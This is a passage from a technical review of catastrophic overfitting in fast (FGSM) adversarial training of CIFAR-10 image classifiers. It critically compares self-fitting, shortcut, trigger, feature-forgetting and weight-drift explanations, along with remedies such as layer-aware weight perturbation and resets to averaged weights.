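FGSM computes each perturbation from the image, its correct label and the network's weights. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He and colleagues (2023) propose that the network learns to recognise the resulting pattern and takes the label from it. They call this self-fitting, since the information comes from the network itself. Self-fitting resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw on ImageNet, but He and colleagues think it could be a main cause of catastrophic overfitting.

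Their key experiment used perturbations that conflicted with the images. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation that should make the network less likely to predict that label, and counted how often the network predicted it anyway. Random guessing would match the label 10% of the time, and a network that hasn't collapsed should match it less often. After a collapse at 16/255, the network predicted the random label more than 90% of the time, compared with only about 40% at 8/255.

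Suppose the network follows the perturbation on some images and ignores it on the rest, where it matches the random label one time in ten. A score of 40% then means it follows the perturbation on about a third of the images, and a score of 90% means it does so on nearly nine tenths. So at 8/255, the budget in most studies, the network still ignores the perturbation on most images. The score also kept rising with further training after the collapse. At least part of this ability therefore develops after the attack has already failed, which counts against it as a cause of the collapse.

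He and colleagues also doubt that perturbations become meaningless after a collapse, because clean accuracy at 16/255 is then low. The clean accuracy of Kim and colleagues' collapsed networks is also evidence against this explanation.

They also looked for the part of the network that detects the pattern. The first layer of their 18-layer ResNet has 64 channels, each the output of one filter, and they removed the channel whose output varied most across the training images. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy stayed near 76%, changing by only 0.4 points. Removing a channel the same way from a network that had not collapsed lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. But in a wider network with 16 first-layer channels, removing one after collapse also lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

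Removing the channel took away the network's resistance to FGSM but did not make it robust, since accuracy under PGD stayed near zero. When training continued with the channel's weights set to zero, the network quickly became robust again and later collapsed again, so other channels can evidently take over the same role. These experiments left out weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to make the collapse occur reliably. A single channel may dominate less in ordinary training.

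Training can also collapse when the attack uses more than one gradient. At 16/255, it still collapsed when each FGSM step started from a point found by seven steps of PGD. It also collapsed with multi-step attacks whose steps were each 12/255 or longer, regardless of the number of steps. Either self-fitting or overshooting can explain this.

He et al. report that aligning the gradients at an image and at its FGSM point doesn't prevent the collapse, and suggest that the network can exploit the label information at the FGSM point. Their result conflicts with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier finding that using the FGSM point for the alignment made little difference. The two experiments used different settings, so either result may depend on details such as the missing weight decay.

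### Covering the evidence in the image

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, instead pick out channels by comparing each one's output on a clean image with its output on the attacked version. In a collapsed network, the same few channels changed greatly across different images, while the rest hardly changed. When they set the affected channels to zero, the network correctly classified many attacked images it had misclassified, and clean accuracy fell only slightly. They conclude that the perturbation leaves the evidence in the image intact but masks it with a stronger signal.

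The attacks were computed on the complete network and reused on the version with channels removed, so the test shows which channels those perturbations relied on. The smaller network may still not be robust, because a new attack computed on it could target the remaining channels.

Their interventions during training are more informative. At a budget of 12/255, they penalised the difference between activations for attacked images and for randomly perturbed ones. With a strong enough penalty, this prevented the collapse at one of the five places in the network where they tried it. At the other four, training either still collapsed or failed completely. They could also cause a collapse at 8/255, where their method was otherwise stable, by increasing the difference in selected channels. The added patterns of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues likewise caused a collapse that would not otherwise have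 occurred. But increasing the difference directly rewards the network for reacting strongly to perturbations, so a loss of robustness isn't very surprising.

### A shortcut in the early layers

In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) followed the collapse layer by layer. They trained an 18-layer network at 16/255 using FGSM from a random start, added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time, and recorded how much the loss changed. When the network was most robust, its early layers were less sensitive to this noise than its late ones. As the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first, and by the end they were by far the most sensitive.

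The largest singular values of the early filters, which measure how strongly a filter can amplify its input, nearly tripled. Lin and colleagues propose that a few large weights there form a "pseudo-robust shortcut", which resists the one-step attack without any real robustness. They tested this by deleting weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network:

- Deleting small weights changed almost nothing.
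- Deleting randomly chosen weights lowered accuracy under FGSM from 26% to 6% as the share of deleted weights grew, while accuracy under PGD rose slightly.
- Deleting only the largest 10% lowered FGSM accuracy by 22 points and raised PGD accuracy to 2.65%.

Deleting large weights from the last four convolutional layers had less effect, which supports the claim about where the resistance to FGSM comes from. The paper also takes the rise in PGD accuracy as proof that relying on the shortcut triggers the collapse. This is much harder to accept, because random guessing would reach 10%, so at 2.65% almost no robustness had returned.

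Their remedy, layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation (LAP), disturbs the weights during training so that a shortcut can't settle. It pushes each layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss, by an amount proportional to

$$\lambda_l=\beta\left(1-\Big(\frac{\ln l}{\ln (L+1)}\Big)^{\gamma}\right)$$

for layer l out of L, where β sets the overall strength and γ is 0.3. In a network with 18 layers, the second layer gets about 35% of the first layer's push and the last gets less than 1%. The backward pass that computes the attack also supplies the direction for the weights, so an epoch takes only 7% longer than with FGSM.

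LAP prevented random-start FGSM from collapsing at 16/255, raising its accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 15.69%. With the noisier N-FGSM attack, LAP reached 8.85% at 32/255, where N-FGSM alone collapsed and PGD-10 training reached 10.88%. Perturbing only the first layer's weights did not prevent the collapse, so the shortcut is not confined to one layer. Random weight perturbations did prevent it, but with lower accuracy (11.22% at 16/255). LAP may therefore work by keeping the weights out of any configuration that small changes would disrupt, whether or not that configuration is a shortcut in the early layers.

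### The trigger account

A backdoor is a hidden response that someone plants in a network by training it on images with a particular pattern, called a trigger. The network behaves normally until the trigger appears. Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a collapsed network has a similar response to FGSM perturbations, although nobody planted it.

Zhao and colleagues first compared the perturbations for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These formed separate groups while the network was still robust, but after the collapse the groups overlapped and the measured distance between them fell to zero. They argue that a separate pathway now dominates the gradient, and that the part of the perturbation that reveals the class is small compared with the rest. This would explain why the groups overlap even though triggers must differ between classes to reveal the label.

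To test for this small part, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a penalty that pushes every new perturbation away from its class average:

$$-\alpha\,\lVert \delta_{\text{sign}}-\bar\delta_{y}\rVert_2 .$$

Here δ_sign contains the gradient's signs for one image, and δ̄_y is the average for its class. If the collapse requires a pattern common to the class, the penalty should prevent it, and it did. At 16/255, FGSM training from a random start ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty and 14.76% with it. The penalty also worked on CIFAR-100 and with a second training method, which needed a penalty 100 times as strong.

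A remedy that works doesn't prove the explanation behind it, as noise and shorter steps have already shown. The penalty also depends on the weights only through signs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The code presumably replaces the sign with something smoother, but without knowing the replacement, it is hard to tell what the penalty changes. In another of the paper's comparisons, perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, but the network's predictions were more uniform under FGSM.

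Training on clean images is a standard way to remove a backdoor, so Zhao and colleagues tried it on collapsed networks. Once a network had collapsed, they fine-tuned it on clean images for one epoch and then resumed FGSM training. With FGSM from a random start, fine-tuning the whole network left all three runs robust at the end, with 15.11% accuracy under AutoAttack. Fine-tuning only part of the network failed in all three runs. They report that even where fine-tuning helped, the collapse tended to return, because fine-tuning removes the hidden response but not its cause.

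Clean images can help a network regain robustness because ordinary training does nothing to keep FGSM harmless. One-step attacks work well on ordinary networks, so an epoch of clean training can make the attack effective again, and FGSM training then rebuilds the robustness. This would happen whether the network had been relying on a trigger, a feature of the images or a highly curved loss, so the result doesn't favour any of these explanations over the others.

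A more lasting remedy penalises weights far from their layer's average. It prevented the collapse in all three runs at 16/255, while an ordinary penalty on squared weights did not. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the resistance to FGSM depends on large weights.

The same penalty helps with "unlearnable" data, images to which someone has added class patterns so that networks trained on them learn little else. With patterns of size 6/255, ordinary training gave 10.05% accuracy on clean images, and adding the penalty raised this to 86.48%. With patterns of size 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 46.57%. Zhao and colleagues regard catastrophic overfitting as a version of this problem with weaker triggers. They leave open whether triggers extracted from a collapsed network could cause a new collapse, which would be the most direct test of their account.

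### Forgetting the features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) describes what a network loses in the collapse. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the features in the last hidden layer, so each feature's contribution is its activation times its weight. Wei and colleagues average these contributions over the attacked images of each class, then take the cosine between the averages for each pair of classes. A high cosine means the network uses the same features for both classes.

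Their measure is the sum of all the positive cosines, which can be at most 90 because CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of different classes. After a collapse in single-step training, the sum was 2.1, an average of about 0.02 per pair. In PGD training, it was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training.

The PGD result shows that forgetting shared features is not enough to cause a collapse. Robust accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 42.5%, while the measure fell by almost two thirds. Wei and colleagues attribute this gradual forgetting to the labels. A wheel on a car also raises the score for trucks, so a network can lower its training loss by ignoring wheels, even though they help it rule out the other eight classes.

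That explanation does not account for a sudden loss under FGSM. The measure also uses attacked images, and a collapsed network misclassifies almost all of them, so some of the drop may reflect those errors. Networks from ordinary training also score low on it, so the finding mainly shows that a collapsed network resembles an ordinarily trained one.

### Weight drift

Pan looks for the cause in the weights themselves. He trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved two versions every 100 batches. One had the current weights w. The other had a running average of them, w̄, which each update changes by

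$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w ,$$

so that it mostly reflects the last few thousand updates. The table shows the current weights at two successive checkpoints.

| Measurement | Before the collapse | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. To see what separates the two versions, Pan moved in a straight line from one to the other:

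$$w(t)=\bar w+t\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le t\le 1 .$$

He recomputed the attack at each point and repeated this for 12 pairs of checkpoints. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along any path. On the paths to collapsed weights, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, mostly after about two thirds of the distance. The training loss was no better at the collapsed end than at the robust end.

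Pan concludes that the weights drift. Weight updates follow the slope of the training loss, which is almost zero along a nearly flat path. Random variation between batches can then move the weights along the path, and the slope is too small to move them back. This extends the point that the training loss contains no term for the harmful perturbations that FGSM misses.

The 7.5% figure may make the path look flatter than it is. The benchmark's training setup uses label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of the target probability over the wrong classes. With ten classes and the usual definition of smoothing, the lowest possible loss is about 1.44, while predicting equal probabilities for every class gives 2.30. If the measured loss includes this smoothing and is around 1.9, a 7.5% change is 0.14, or about a sixth of the range between those two values. That is still small compared with the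 drop in robustness, but it may be enough to give the movement a direction.

Pan's argument that random drift cancels out in the average but builds up in the current weights also has a gap. If the weights drift randomly and nothing pulls them back, their average drifts too. The expected squared distance of a simple average from the starting point is about a third of that of the current weights, and both grow in proportion to time. A running average follows the current weights with a delay. The data fit a delay fairly well. In four of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights, while in the other seven it had not collapsed by the end of training. The average eventually collapsed in all nine CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could check.

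### Resetting the weights to their average

If the averaged weights are still robust when the current weights have collapsed, training can resume from the average. Pan measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the averaged weights replace the current ones. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and a run can have no more than five.

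The threshold is based on past runs. Over 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, but in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse it was at least 9.6 points below.

Pan combined the reset with a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | AutoAttack |
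|---|---|
| Penalty without resets, two runs that survived | 50.67% |
| Penalty without resets, two runs that collapsed | 7.57% and 7.48% |
| Penalty with resets, average of four runs | 50.45% |
| One run, threshold of 8 points | 50.61% |
| The same run, threshold of 10 points | 7.94% |
| The same run, reset at epoch 18 regardless of accuracy | 49.99% |
| Plain FGSM with resets | 38.34% |
| Plain FGSM with a constant pull towards the average | 0.00% |

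The four-run average almost matches the 50.49% that PGD training with weight averaging reaches, and the runs took about half as long. But only one of the four runs needed a reset, so the average is little evidence of how reliably resets work. Pan notes that even if four runs show no collapse, the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%.

The three results for a single run are better evidence. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, when the average already included too much of the drift, and the run failed. A reset at a fixed time worked almost as well as one triggered by the drop in accuracy, so the network recovered because it was reset to the average.

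On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the method reached 27.15% and 20.47%, both above PGD training with weight averaging. No reset occurred in those runs, so the scores are evidence that the penalty on output differences helps, but not evidence for the drift account.

Resets do little for plain FGSM training, which scored 38.34% with them, close to the 37.28% it scored without them in the benchmark. When Pan removed the limit on the number of resets, 68 occurred in 100 epochs, each to an average that was getting worse. He explains that plain FGSM training drifts in a persistent direction, which carries the average along.

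This concession matters for the whole account because plain FGSM is the standard example of catastrophic overfitting, and Pan measured the nearly flat path on it. If the weights in plain FGSM training keep moving in one direction, random variation can't be the only cause.

### Where the damage is

The accounts appear to disagree about which part of the network fails. Lin and colleagues point to large weights in the first five layers, while He and colleagues point to one channel in the first layer. Pan found that the weights changed most in the later layers, and then restored the 20% of tensors (blocks of weights) that had changed most. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Restoring randomly chosen weights lowered accuracy.

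These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Removing a channel or some large weights destroys the resistance to FGSM, so that resistance seems to depend on a small part of the network. None of the three interventions brought back much accuracy under PGD, so real robustness apparently depends on weights throughout the network.

### Which images fail first

Pan also followed 1,000 held-out images through the collapse. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the typical one. These images had smaller margins when clean, meaning a smaller gap between the score of the correct class and that of the highest-scoring wrong class. In a second run with a different random seed, images failed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

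In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such images directly. They sorted each batch of 128 images by the network's confidence, split it into groups, and raised the perturbation budget for one group while keeping it at 8/255 for the rest. Training did not collapse when the most confident quarter of a batch had a budget of 16/255, but it tended to collapse when the least confident quarter did. With 32 groups of four images, raising the budget to 12/255 for the least confident group could cause a collapse.

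This supports the earlier suggestion that a collapse spreads from a few images on which the attack overshoots. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also reports a link between the size of the training loss and catastrophic overfitting. These findings do little to explain why the loss bends near those images, since images with small margins would probably fail first under any of the explanations.

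### Does the label come from the image or the perturbation?

In all the accounts, robustness to PGD disappears while the training attack becomes harmless, the loss becomes strongly curved, and a working attack can make a collapsed network robust again. The accounts differ on what the network uses to classify the training images once FGSM has failed, and on what caused this change.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that the network gets the label from the image. Their collapsed network followed the added pattern even on clean test images, which had no adversarial perturbation. He and colleagues argue that the label comes from the perturbation, since their network followed random labels that the image couldn't have supplied. Neither experiment refutes the other, because a network can use both sources.

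The size of the perturbation budget probably decides which source matters more. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues worked mainly at 4/255 and 6/255, where perturbations are faint. Random labels determined about a third of the network's predictions at 8/255 and almost nine tenths at 16/255. Timing may also matter. The random-label score rose after the collapse, so a network could first rely on easy features in the images and only later learn to use the perturbations. That would be consistent with Kim and colleagues' networks, which classified attacked images better than clean ones long after their collapse.

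### Preference or drift?

If a preference for easy features drives the collapse, the data should determine whether it happens. The injection experiments strongly support this, because with the same network and attack, whether training collapsed depended on the pattern's strength and its overlap with the photographs. Random drift alone doesn't predict that. We would also have to assume that some images make the path to collapse flatter or shorter.

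The drift account better explains the moment of collapse. If the network moved because another solution fit the training objective better, its training loss should have fallen, but Pan found no lower loss at the collapsed end of the path. Clean accuracy, however, rose by seven points, as one would expect if the network was returning to features that work well on clean images. Training loss may fall later. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under FGSM had doubled once the collapse was complete, which must have lowered the training loss.

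Chance seems to play a larger part in some methods than in others. Pan's three plain FGSM runs all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, closer together than random drift alone would suggest, although they shared a learning rate schedule. With the penalty on output differences, half of the runs collapsed. A weak tendency to collapse, combined with random variation, could produce both results.

Three experiments could separate the explanations. The table shows what each one predicts in its simplest form.

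| Experiment | Preference for easy image features | Label read from the perturbation | Undirected drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart training many times from one checkpoint just before a collapse, each time with a new order of batches | weights move in similar directions | weights move in similar directions | weights move in unrelated directions |
| Run the random-label test every few batches | score rises only after robustness falls, if at all | score rises before robustness falls | score rises only after robustness falls, if at all |
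| Make the updates noisier on images whose overlap with the added pattern has been removed | still no collapse | collapse possible at large budgets | collapse becomes more likely |

The restarts would be the most useful, because they need no artificial features and directly test the central claim of the drift account. They would have to be run on unmodified images, with both plain FGSM and a method whose runs collapse only some of the time. If the weights moved in a common direction, one could add that direction to the weights of a network that had not collapsed and see which test images the network classified differently. Repeating this with and without fine detail in the images would show whether the direction corresponds to a natural feature.
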